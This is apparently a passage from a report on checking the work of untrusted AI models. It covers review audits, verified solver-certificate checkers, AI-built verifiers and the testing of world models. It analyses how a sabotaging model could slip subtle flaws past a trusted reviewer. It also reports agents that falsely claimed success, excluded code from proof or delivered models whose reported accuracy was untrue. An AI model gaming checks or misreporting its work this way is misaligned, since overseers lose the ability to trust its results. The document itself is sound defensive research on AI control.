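The existing proof then carries over too. The equivalence proof must cover every program, because any two true theorems are trivially equivalent, since each can be proved without the other. An equivalence about one finished controller might therefore show nothing about meaning. Automatic tools can't always find an equivalence proof. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statements, their tools proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

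### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose the company has 1,000 statements and 10 of them have been altered so that they no longer mean what it asked for. The trusted model catches 70% of altered statements and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. People read everything it flags:

$$0.70 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990 = 7 + 49.5 \approx 57.$$

Three altered statements pass. These rates are close to the rough rates for Aristotle's translations, so they are plausible for unintentional mistakes. The company reads 94% less and leaves 70% fewer flaws undetected, which is a good result for a review that takes little effort.

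This assumes that people recognise all seven altered statements among the 57 they read. If they recognise only 90% of those seven, about 3.7 altered statements pass in total. Seven alarms in eight are false, so readers may well become careless.

The result gets much worse if a saboteur chose the flaws, because 70% is an average over different kinds of flaw. Suppose 80% of honest mistakes are plain and the reviewer catches 85% of those, while 20% are subtle and it catches 10%. The overall rate is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.70$, as before. A saboteur who uses only subtle flaws faces the 10% rate. The table also includes the 17% that Zhou and colleagues measured for one reviewer with a strong author:

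| Flaws | Catch rate | Altered statements that pass | Statements people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual mix of honest mistakes | 70% | 3 | 57 |
| Flaws caught as rarely as Qwen3-32B's errors | 17% | 8.3 | 51 |
| Only subtle flaws | 10% | 9 | 51 |

The number of statements people read hardly changes, because most of the alarms were already false. The company would get about as many alarms as usual, even though three times as many altered statements got through.

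Adding a second trusted model may not solve the problem. If it had the same rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only 0.9 altered statements would pass in the honest case, and people would read about 106 statements. But Gemini caught none of GPT-5.2's three misses, which suggests that even honest mistakes may not be independent. If each model catches only 10% of the subtle flaws, about eight still pass.

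People can also read a random sample of the statements that the trusted model approved. If the company draws the sample after the work is finished, the author can't plan its alterations to avoid it. With nine altered statements among roughly 950 approved ones, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and finding one would justify reading the rest. If the author altered only one statement, the chance falls to about 11%.

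A single altered statement can do serious harm if it concerns the machine above the town. The company should therefore rank the machines by how much harm a failure would do and have people read the statements for the most dangerous ones, regardless of how the trusted model rates them. Fifty extra statements would roughly double the reading, but the trusted model would then be the sole check only for machines whose failure would do relatively little harm.

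## Accepting a verifier written by an untrusted model

After people have reviewed the statements, a company still needs programs to check the work behind them. Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, checks Lean proofs. But the company might also need a program that checks certificates in a new format, or one that translates a controller's code into questions for a solver, and an AI is now the obvious choice to write both. Letting an untrusted AI write these programs is riskier than letting it write proofs, because a single flaw in a checking program can let through bad work on all 1,000 machines.

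The company can treat the checking program like any other program from an untrusted author, demanding a proof that everything the program accepts is true and having people review the exact statement being proved. But something has to check that proof, and the tools that verify ordinary programs usually rely on large solvers with known bugs.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

A program verifier uses a solver to search for a counterexample, such as a starting level and a length of time that would make a tank overflow. If the solver finds one, it answers "satisfiable" and gives the counterexample, which anyone can check. An answer of "unsatisfiable" includes nothing to check, so the user can't tell from it whether no counterexample exists or the solver missed one.

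Solvers make mistakes, partly because they are so big. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the two solvers that program verifiers mostly use. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports that a six-month search found 20 bugs in each. One bug made z3 wrongly answer "satisfiable", but the example it gave was invalid, so checking it would reveal the mistake. *Once4All* (2025) describes an earlier search that led to 43 confirmed bugs, including four soundness bugs. Three of the confirmed z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for over six years.

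A small problem shows what a certificate for "unsatisfiable" looks like. Let $x$ and $y$ each be true or false, and require all four of these clauses to hold:

1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

With two variables we could simply try all four combinations, and each one breaks a clause. With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, so we need an argument instead. Suppose $x$ is false. Then clause 1 requires $y$ to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so $x$ has to be true. But then clause 3 requires $y$ to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, which is a contradiction. The certificate for this argument has two lines:

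| Line | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $x$ | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy | 5, 3, 4 |

The hints list the earlier lines the checker needs, in order. To check line 5, the checker sets $x$ to false, uses clause 1 to derive that $y$ is true, and confirms that clause 2 is now false. It never has to search for the right clauses, so the program can be short. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced this hinted format, called LRAT, along with a checker that its designers had proved correct. That checker verified a proof of 68,667 clauses in under nine seconds.

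A claim that a plan is optimal needs the same kind of evidence. Suppose a planner produces a schedule for inspecting all the tanks in a total of 412 hours and reports that no schedule takes less time. The schedule shows that 412 is possible. To show that no lower total is possible, the planner has to prove that the requirements, together with the constraint "the total is less than 412", are unsatisfiable. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind for automated planners, using a proof format that handles sums directly.

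Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, calls a part of such a system trusted if a fault in it could lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault could at most make the check fail. When the solver has to supply a certificate, it counts as adversarial, so its half a million lines of code don't need to be trusted.

The price is computing time, and sometimes a great deal of data. Szeider rechecked a result in geometry, that any 30 points in general position include six that form an empty convex hexagon. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates, which Lean checked as they arrived, without saving any of them. By Szeider's estimate, checking added between a fifth and a quarter to the solvers' computing time. (Szeider doesn't claim the final theorem from this run, because an early version of the tool recorded the partial results in a form that can't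 be combined.)

Szeider's tool relies on native evaluation, which it is sensible to reject in proofs from an untrusted author. Native evaluation is easier to defend here because the owner can decide in advance which program runs natively, and the untrusted model supplies only data. The kernel could instead replay every step, but the existing Lean command for that ran out of memory on a certificate of only 63 MB.

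### How Philipp had AI agents build checkers

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp had AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, write certificate checkers for three kinds of solver. SAT solvers handle clauses like those above. SMT solvers, such as z3, also handle arithmetic and data structures. Answer-set solvers look for collections of facts that fit a set of rules, for example a possible attack on a security protocol. The work on each checker went roughly as follows:

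1. The agents write a specification in Isabelle. It defines what a problem means and which certificate steps are allowed.
2. They prove in Isabelle that a checker following those rules is sound, and Isabelle turns the definitions into a working program, the reference checker.
3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust. They verify it with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
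4. A human reviews the specification for intent, and AI reviewers search it for counterexamples. It is then frozen, and the agents that work from it may report a problem with it but may not edit it.
5. A trust manifest lists everything that the result still takes on trust, including every unproved assumption in the code.
6. A separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and reruns every check, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

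For clauses, the soundness theorem says that for every formula $F$ and certificate $P$,

$$\mathrm{check}(F,P) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; F \text{ is unsatisfiable.}$$

The theorem holds regardless of who wrote the checker or the certificate, so it is useful with an untrusted model. But it covers only soundness, and a checker that rejects everything would satisfy it. The owner therefore also needs evidence that the checker accepts certificates from real problems.

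A certificate must also be about the right problem, and Sundance's were sometimes about the wrong one. Philipp's SMT checkers guard against such mismatches by reading the original problem themselves and confirming that every assumption the proof uses is still in force there. The agents also had to modify z3 to make it write certificates. Where z3 can't yet justify a step, it leaves an explicit gap, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one.

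The manifest responds to a problem in Philipp's earlier project on security software. An agent that couldn't prove some conditions marked them as assumptions and reported success. Philipp then forbade this in the agents' instructions, and the agents began excluding code from proof in many places instead. Some exclusions were legitimate, so he couldn't ban them outright. A list that a program compares with the code suits this situation better than an instruction.

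Even a verified checker can print the wrong verdict. In an early version, a program with its "accept" and "reject" exits swapped still passed verification, because the theorem covered the decision but not the printed message. The agents extended the proof to cover which exit the program takes. The few lines that print the message remain trusted, and the manifest freezes them too.

### What the checkers certified, and at what cost

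Philipp tested the SMT checkers on the 3,726 queries that Verus sends to z3 when it verifies 20 packages of Rust code. Three packages were the fast checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the queries, and a separate Isabelle checker for fixed-width machine numbers accepted the other 16. All the tests ran on a laptop.

| Code | Queries | Verus's own time (seconds) | Time to check its queries (seconds) |
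|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 | 545 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 | 743 |
| Clause checker | 195 | 18 | 32 |
| 17 examples | 193 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 | 1,345 |

Philipp's claim that checking takes about as long as verification is fair, since the totals are nearly equal. But the ratio ranges from about 0.6 for the SMT checker to more than 7 for the answer-set checker, so anyone planning for different code should allow for the higher figure.

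The answer-set solver clingo ran 16,015 times under 100 combinations of settings. It wrote no proof in 322 runs because the settings were unsupported, and 31 more runs produced no valid proof. Both answer-set checkers accepted the proofs from the other 15,662. Writing the proofs made clingo about 16% slower.

These figures show that the checkers don't reject everything. As Philipp acknowledges, the figures don't predict how often the checkers would accept certificates from other people's code, because he or his agents wrote all 20 packages and the agents designed the certificate format around what Verus produces. For instance, a query that uses text strings would come back as "not certified".

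The amount that people had to read is the other important result:

| Material | Lines | What vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle specifications | 2,546 | Human review |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | Human review, and tests against the Isabelle checkers |
| Trusted code that reads input, runs the checkers and prints verdicts | 8,458 | Tests, and in most cases a second version |
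| Tools that enforce the process | 1,357 | Tests |
| Isabelle theories and proofs | 44,653 | Isabelle's kernel |
| Rust code and proofs for the fast checkers | 87,245 | Verus |

The agents wrote about 26 lines of Isabelle and Rust for every line that a human reviewed. The specification for the clause checker is 26 lines of Isabelle, while the one for machine numbers is 895 because the rules for rounding are complicated. Whether a human can properly review a verifier therefore depends a lot on what it verifies.

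The two middle rows are more concerning. They total 9,815 lines that have to be right and that no human read, almost twice as many as humans reviewed. (Philipp counted whole files, so some of those lines don't strictly need to be trusted.) He accepts this because other versions or systematic tests cover the parsers and the manifest names them. That seems reasonable for honest errors. If the author might be a saboteur, it would be safer to have people read those lines too, and a company would have to do that only once for all its machines. A trial in which Philipp planted defects supports this, since the verified checkers stopped every false proof but the surrounding tools had gaps.

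The two checkers aren't fully independent, which limits how much using both helps. The agents that wrote the Rust versions had read the Isabelle theories, and almost all the agents were the same model. Philipp points out that running the agents in separate sessions doesn't make their errors independent. The two proofs do at least go through different tools.

### Defects in existing solvers and checkers

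Comparing the new checkers with established tools revealed defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. Philipp reported most of them on 18 November 2026, and the last column shows their status three days later.

| Tool | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| z3 (solver) | Wrong answers about finite sets, and about division under two optional settings | Closed three reports, two with a fix |
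| clasp, the search engine inside clingo | A wrong "unsatisfiable", a wrong optimum, and an invalid solution | Fixed |
| Boolector and Bitwuzla (solvers) | Misread which variable a name referred to | Not reported: a newer Bitwuzla fixes it, and Boolector is no longer maintained |
| Sundance (solver) | Proved a different problem from the one in the file | Fix planned |
| drat-trim (checker) | Misread numbers written with a leading zero | None yet |
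| lrat-check (checker, supplied with drat-trim) | Accepted some proofs whose last step doesn't follow | None yet, though someone had already proposed a fix |
| lrat-trim (checker) | Accepted a proof of a formula that has a solution | Confirmed; the development version rejects it |

The z3 defect produced a wrong "unsatisfiable" on a simple problem. The problem is to find a set $B$ of numbers chosen from 0, 1, 2 and 3, such that $B$ contains 0 and the union of $B$ with itself has four members. The set of all four numbers is a solution, but z3 with its default settings reported that there was none.

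The defects in the proof checkers are more worrying, because people use those programs so that they don't have to trust a solver. A short, simple checker can still accept invalid proofs if nobody has proved it sound. Philipp's two clause checkers, by comparison, agreed on all 14,555 cases in one set of tests and accepted none of the roughly 3,200 invalid proofs among them.

The published standard for SMT solvers has mistakes too. The definition of one operation has a misplaced bracket, and the definition of another, read literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. The specifications follow the evidently intended meaning. Somebody has to review that choice, because a proof can't establish which meaning was intended.

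### Checking a checker with a tool that trusts a solver

Verus accepts a program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query about it. So the proofs of the Rust checkers initially relied on z3, even though the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust it. A bug in z3 could have led Verus to accept a faulty checker.

Philipp avoids this circularity with the reference checkers, whose soundness proofs are checked by Isabelle's kernel, without Verus or z3. When Verus verifies the Rust checkers, z3 now produces a certificate for each of its 3,533 answers, and an Isabelle checker checks them all. The Rust checkers also check most of them, which would be circular on its own but is harmless as an extra check. The reference checkers are too slow to replace the Rust ones in everyday use. On the largest answer-set proof, the Rust checker was 30 to 45 times faster.

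Certifying the solver's answers doesn't catch errors in how the verifier translates a claim into a solver query. Suppose Verus has to show that a tank's level never passes 1,000 litres, but a bug in its translation turns 1,000 into 10,000. The solver then looks for a level above 10,000, correctly finds none, and produces a valid certificate, so every check passes even though the tank can still overflow.

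One remedy is to prove the translator correct once, for every possible program. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) does this for part of Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. But *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) argues that this is generally not feasible for the verifiers people use in practice, because they are complex and keep changing. It instead modifies a verifier called Boogie to produce a certificate for each successful run, which Isabelle uses to check that run's translation. This is called translation validation. It adds work to every run, but a new version of the translator doesn't invalidate a large proof.

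Verus translates Rust into one intermediate language, then into a second, and finally into z3 queries. Philipp validates the last step. A program generated from Isabelle independently computes what each query should be, compares that with the query Verus sent, and passes the exact text it validated to the certificate checkers. All 3,726 queries also passed this comparison.

To build this validator, the agents first had to define in Isabelle what the second intermediate language means. Four of six reviews of this definition found serious faults, although the validator had reported complete success every time. In one case, two programs disagreed about how to read a symbol, so a false query was both validated and certified. Philipp considers this the strongest evidence for his design, because independent reviewers caught what the agents' own tests had missed. It is also a reason for caution,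 because it is hard to say what a seventh review would have found.

Besides Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and the parsers, several parts of the chain remain trusted:

- The translation from Rust into the second intermediate language has no validation. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus accept a false claim. Certificates can't reveal them, because z3 answers the resulting queries correctly.
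- Verus comes with a standard library that has proofs of its own. A separate run certified 95.9% of them, and 87 conditions still rest on z3 alone.
- The theorem about the translation and the theorem about the certificates fit together by a written argument that no machine has checked.

Philipp argues that the three known bugs don't matter for his results, since the checkers don't use the features involved and an Isabelle checker also accepts every certificate he counts. This is convincing for the certificates in his tests. But someone who runs only a fast checker, because the reference checker is too slow, is trusting Verus's translation of the fast checker's code. For the tank above the town, it would be worth waiting for both checkers.

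### A verified checker inside the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs called eBPF programs into the operating system's kernel (its core, not to be confused with a proof kernel). Linux first analyses each program for safety, but this analysis rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records into a space of 800 bytes. The first takes $u$ bytes and the second at most $800-u$, so they always fit. But the analysis tracks only that each length lies between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the total could reach 1,600 and rejects the program.

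Recent projects let the user supply a proof in such cases. The Linux kernel generates the condition for a violation, a solver outside the kernel proves that the condition is unsatisfiable, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof certificate. In this example, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. There is no reason to trust whoever sends it, so it is much like work that a company receives from an untrusted model.

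The first such checker was about 5,000 lines of unverified C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to formalise its rules. It accepted some steps without checking them, including 7.2% of the steps in one collection of real certificates. One rule was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-width numbers in a computer, where 64 × 2 can come out as −128. They discovered this error when their proof of the rule failed. They also confirmed that the old checker could accept forged certificates.

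Claude and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the replacement, Keel, and its proofs in Lean, while the human researchers chose the design and the theorems. The theorems cover more than Philipp's soundness theorem does. They guarantee that Keel never accepts a false certificate, never corrupts memory, frees all the memory it uses, and finishes within time and memory limits proportional to the size of the input. The last guarantee matters because even a sound checker is dangerous inside an operating system if a stranger can stall it.

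Keel also avoids the circularity, because Lean's kernel checks all of its proofs without having to trust a solver. This takes a lot more proof. The checker is about 6,600 lines of C, and more than 65,000 lines of proof connect the C to its specification and bound its resource use. Few teams would have written that much by hand for one component, but AI may make it practical.

The proofs didn't make Keel slow or overly strict. It reached the same verdicts as the old checker on 1,588 program files, and it accepted 16 valid certificates from a separate set that the old checker had rejected. It was 1.3 times faster overall but used slightly more memory. People still have to trust the part of Linux that produces the condition, the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset, the description of how Linux's own functions behave, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.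 The translation problem remains because if Linux produces the wrong condition, Keel will correctly check a proof about that wrong condition.

### A chain of checkers from Lean to a chip design

The trusted base also includes the hardware that the controller runs on. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a group of Claude agents that produced a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design, each verified to some degree. The work took five weeks on consumer subscriptions. Hickey specialises in formal methods, so others might not manage the same.

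In the hardware chain, Lean's kernel checks the link from the specification to the design that Lean generates. The design is then converted to Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and then to a list of connected components. Lean can't read Verilog in general, so SAT-based tools compare the versions. Such a tool uses a solver to search for an input on which two circuits behave differently, and concludes that they are equivalent if the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Without a certificate, these links depend on an answer that nobody can inspect.

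A different agent built each of the three checkers for this chain. The checkers disagreed twice, and the project resolved both cases by comparing the files byte by byte. Such disagreements are useful because the owner can learn from them that something is wrong before anyone relies on the result.

The chip achieves less than the paper's title suggests. In the version submitted on 10 August 2026, only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from circuits that Lean had generated from checked definitions. Agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. A comparison can show that the final component list matches that Verilog, but not that the Verilog is correct. Hickey discloses these proportions and also reports that no human reviewed any of the project's proofs. The claim that no incorrect proof entered the record is less impressive than it sounds, because the project admitted only proofs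 that the kernel had accepted.

One of Hickey's methods could help with any verifier from an untrusted model. Along with each specification, the agents supply a simpler restatement and a proof that the full specification implies it. A reviewer who reads only the restatement may miss some of what was proved, but can't be misled into thinking that more was proved. For a certificate checker, the restatement could be "if this program accepts, the formula has no solution". The reviewer would still have to check the definitions of "formula" and "solution", which take only a few lines for plain clauses.

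The chip doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027, and until then nobody can test whether it behaves as designed.

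## Testing a world model written by an untrusted model

A world model describes something physical, so it needs to be tested against the physical world, just as Hickey's chip will get its first real test when somebody switches it on. A proof checker can't do this because it only compares one file with another. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 (no model) to 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). They would put a model written by an AI at 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

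### Three separate questions

The owner of a world model needs to know whether it is consistent, whether the code implements it, and whether it describes the world. Machines can help a lot with the first two questions.

A kernel can check that a model's assumptions are consistent by confirming that some example meets them all, as it can for any theorem. Simple programs can check that the probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1 and that no action leads to an undefined state. Formalising a model can also expose assumptions that its author never stated. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) uses Lean to formalise a lemma from a standard textbook on building models from data. One step of the proof needed an extra condition. The lemma holds with probability 1, although its wording suggests that it holds for every possible sequence of noise.

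A program can sometimes check whether the code implements the model by comparing the two directly. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for MOOSE, a widely used physics simulator in which each object in an input file adds a known term to the equations. The checker works out the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation or using an AI. It accepted all 962 rewrites that did not change the physics. It flagged 1,286 of the 1,313 changes that did, and accepted none of the other 27.

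AI-written simulations often need such a check. When three AI models wrote simulations for 220 requests, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. Among newer models, the figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra, but Song and colleagues had switched off these models' extended reasoning, which probably made them do worse.

The checker also needs a correct list of the intended equations. When the AI wrote that list and misread the request, the checker sometimes reported correct code as wrong, and the AI then changed the code to match its mistake. So the list should come from someone other than the code's author.

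A proof can't establish whether the model describes the world. Suppose two tanks have identical paperwork, but inflow peaks at 2 litres a minute in one and 3 in the other. The kernel receives the same file for both and returns the same verdict, so the owner can't use the verdict to tell which tank is on the site. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider world models proved to be sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics, but even for those, a person would need to supply the width of the pipe.

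A world model can pass every mechanical check and still be unfaithful to what it describes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write formal models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 were mechanically valid, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference version, even ignoring differences in naming. The main error was added structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two modellers can divide the same game into states differently.

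### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

A tank slower than the earlier ones has an inlet valve that takes 40 minutes to shut, and nobody draws water out in the meantime. The controller orders the valve to shut when the tank has 100 litres of headroom (space below the overflow level). In the untrusted model's world model, inflow never exceeds 2 litres a minute. So at most 2 × 40 = 80 litres can arrive after the order, leaving at least 20 litres of headroom, and the kernel accepts the safety proof.

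Now suppose that the true inflow is 3 litres a minute. After the order, 3 × 40 = 120 litres arrive and 20 of them spill onto the floor. Every step of the proof is still correct, since 2 × 40 = 80 and 80 is less than 100.

With headroom $H$, shut-off delay $D$ and inflow limit $q$, the proof needs

$$qD \le H,$$

so this tank is safe for any true inflow up to 100/40 = 2.5 litres a minute. The owner doesn't need to know the inflow exactly. What matters is good evidence that it stays below 2.5 and that the valve really does shut within 40 minutes.

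### AI agents as suppliers of models

*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of AI-written models of physical devices. They treated AI agents like an engineering office from which a client orders a model. Each agent received a short description of a device and some recorded measurements, and had to build a working model from a standard library of physical components. Four of the devices were simulated, ranging from a weight on a spring to a battery-driven drive train, and the fifth was a real switching magnet.

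Two of the 16 combinations of AI model and agent software, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved all four simulated tasks in every attempt. Seven combinations never reached the required accuracy, an error of at most about 1.4 times the sensor noise. The other nine, including the best two, succeeded in 80 of their 138 graded attempts at the simulated tasks.

In 39 of the 58 failures, the model missed the required accuracy even on the data the agent had used to fit it. In 23 of these 39, the agent reported an excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. The original instructions gave the noise level but no pass mark. When Frochte and Schmidt repeated three of the worst cases with a stated pass mark, 13 of 24 attempts succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. A client should state the pass mark in the order.

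The client should also run the delivered file instead of relying on the report. One report listed fitted values within 0.1% of the correct ones, but the file still contained the agent's starting guesses, and its error was 750 times the noise.

Nobody asked these agents to sabotage anything, and a saboteur would presumably avoid such obvious failures. Engineers have long had guidelines for validating simulations, but Frochte and Schmidt point out that these assume the supplier picked the parts, understands the physics and describes the model honestly. The owner of a model written by an untrusted AI can't assume any of that.

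### Five tests, in order

The cheapest tests come first, and each one covers some gaps in the tests before it.

| Test | What a saboteur could leave out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each assumption to a source | An assumption that the model uses but doesn't list, such as "there is only one inlet" | An engineer who walks round the site with the drawings |
| Predict data the author hasn't seen | The conditions in which the model is wrong, if the author helps to choose the data | Whoever holds the data and picks the experiments |
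| Compare with independently built models | Something the other modellers also missed | A modeller who has measured the real device |
| Search for conditions that break the model | A failure that the search found | A second searcher who doesn't rely on the first one's report |
| Monitor the assumptions during use | A quantity that no sensor measures | An operator who compares the list of sensors with the list of assumptions |

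**Tracing assumptions.** Every number should come from a source other than the AI, such as a data sheet, a measurement or a law of physics. For the tank, the 2 litres a minute could come from a meter on the inlet pipe in the wettest season, and the 40 minutes from timing the installed valve.

A drive train model in Frochte and Schmidt's study shows that a world model can predict accurately and still be physically wrong. Its error was at most 1.03 times the sensor noise on every experiment, and it also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But over 20 seconds the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. In a motor of this type, a single constant relates current to torque and speed to voltage. The agent that wrote the model used two constants and fitted them separately, getting 1.158 and 0.614. More measurements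 of current and speed could never have exposed the mistake, because the model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by amounts that exactly cancelled it out. A data sheet would have given the correct values for those three, but comparing power in with power out revealed the error without one.

Reading the file also shows whether the model's parameters correspond to real parts. The magnet's builder read seven of the delivered models. Two of them behaved alike, but the builder would adapt only one to a magnet of a different shape and would refit the other from scratch.

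**Predicting unseen data.** The owner withholds some measurements and checks whether the finished model predicts them. In the study, 72 of the 80 successful models passed the five hidden experiments. The withheld data must be inaccessible to the model's author. The agents in the study could see one set of validation data and were only instructed not to fit their models to it. If the author is untrusted, it is safer to choose the experiments after receiving the model.

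Hidden data are useful only if they come from conditions that matter. Mejari and colleagues prove a very simple case in Lean. A single measurement $y = \varphi\theta$, with known input $\varphi$ and unknown property $\theta$, determines $\theta$ exactly when $\varphi \ne 0$. If $\varphi = 0$, every value of $\theta$ predicts the same result. Similarly, a month of level readings from dry weather may fit the tank's model perfectly and give no information about the inflow after a storm.

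The same thing happened with one of the simulated devices, a sled on a spring, because the recorded data left the friction partly undetermined. Frochte and Schmidt increased either the mass or the spring's stiffness by half, in both the sled and the models. Only six of the 19 models that had passed on the original sled stayed accurate enough. For two other devices, all 39 did. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, states more generally that a world model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone.

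**Comparing independent models.** If two modellers disagree about whether the tank can overflow, at least one of them is wrong, and the owner learns this with little effort. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because modellers can make the same mistake. In eight attempts to model the sled, AI models from four vendors all got its mass wrong by 2.47% to 2.64%, and two of the attempts agreed to four significant figures. The agents had all joined the recorded input values with straight lines, which turned each sudden step into a slightly delayed ramp.

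Using different vendors therefore doesn't make models independent. Using different people, methods and measurements would help more. A second model of the tank is much more useful if its author measures the inflow instead of reading the same drawing the first author used.

**Searching for conditions that break the model.** The formula directly gives the tank's breaking point, an inflow of 2.5 litres a minute. Someone who knows the site then has to consider what could raise the inflow above that rate, such as a storm, a new pump or a second hose.

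Finding the breaking point can be much harder. In the drive train, friction grew with speed, but three successful models from three vendors used a constant friction instead, and the tests didn't reveal the difference. Frochte and Schmidt simulated other loads to find one that would. Even at twice the largest original load, the constant-friction model's error was no more than 1.1 times the noise. The difference became clear only under a load that nearly stopped the drive, at about four times the current. If such loads matter for safety, somebody has to run that experiment, which may be expensive or dangerous on a real machine. An untrusted model can help with this search, as it can with refuting a statement, but if it finds nothing, that is again only weak evidence.

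**Monitoring during use.** Ammann includes run-time monitoring among the tools that Safeguarded AI wants to develop. The monitor would check incoming observations against the world model and alert people to anomalies. For the tank, the monitor could be a flow meter with an alarm set at 2 litres a minute.

The alarm has to come early enough to be useful. If inflow rises to 3 while the tank still has 120 litres of headroom, the controller can order the valve to shut at once. But suppose that inflow rises $t$ minutes after the order. The amount that arrives is then

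$$2t + 3(40 - t) = 120 - t \text{ litres},$$

so any rise within the first 20 minutes causes an overflow unless there is another way to stop or drain the water. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together. A monitor without a backup may only tell the owner that a flood is coming.

Measuring both the water level and the flow is also better than measuring only one. If the level rises faster than the measured flow would raise it, water is coming from a source that the model doesn't include.

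### Using a set of models

All five tests can miss things, so it is risky to rely on one model with one value for each quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to refer to a set of models, or to a set with a probability attached to each member. For a plain set, the proof has to hold in every model. If the owner isn't sure whether inflow peaks at 2 or 3 litres a minute, the proof has to cover 3, and the present design fails. The owner can fit a valve that shuts within 33 minutes, or order the valve to shut sooner and lose some storage. For a tank that overflows at 1,000 litres, the cost in storage looks like this:

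| Highest inflow in the set (litres a minute) | Headroom needed (litres) | Level at which the valve must start to shut (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 920 |
| 3 | 120 | 880 |
| 10 | 400 | 600 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0 |

Allowing for 3 instead of 2 costs 40 litres, which seems cheap. Allowing for 25 makes the tank useless.

Probabilities can avoid this, but they weaken the guarantee. Suppose the owner is 95% confident in a limit of 2 and gives 5% to a limit of 3. With 100 litres of headroom, we can say only that the design is safe with probability 95%. If 1,000 tanks share the same uncertain figure, this could mean a 5% chance that all of them can flood, rather than that about 50 will.

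Small doubts also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that somebody has proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At one step an hour, a year has 8,760 steps. A doubt of one in a million per step gives a guarantee of about 99.1% for the year, but a doubt of one in ten thousand gives only about 42%. The real risk could be much lower than the remaining 58%, since the model may be wrong in harmless ways, but the guarantee wouldn't reflect that.

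It is also unclear where $\varepsilon$ would come from if the model's author is untrusted. The author's past error rate is some guide to the next model only if the author is honest. Ammann's programme aims to support Bayesian uncertainty, which gives each possibility a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, which gives a range of possibilities without probabilities. Knightian uncertainty seems the better fit for an $\varepsilon$ that the author may have chosen in order to mislead. Neither kind of uncertainty helps if every model in the set leaves out the second inlet.

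### What Safeguarded AI has built and changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the most ambitious attempt to try this approach on real physical systems. It originally aimed to show that AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a verified gatekeeper. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams joined the applications part of the programme.

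After ARIA stopped funding specialised AI, the programme changed its applications too. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. Its main focus is now cybersecurity, where Ammann's programme has given eight projects £22 million. The programme says it changed focus because AI had advanced faster than expected and the hope that high-risk AI might never become openly available had proved wrong. Dalrymple added in an interview with ARIA that results come sooner in information technology. The revised thesis also concedes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

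None of these reasons is that the world models turned out to be too hard. Still, the programme has moved from systems that need a model of the physical world to systems that mostly need a model of a computer, where critics had expected formal methods to work best. It plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but it is due to end in late 2027.

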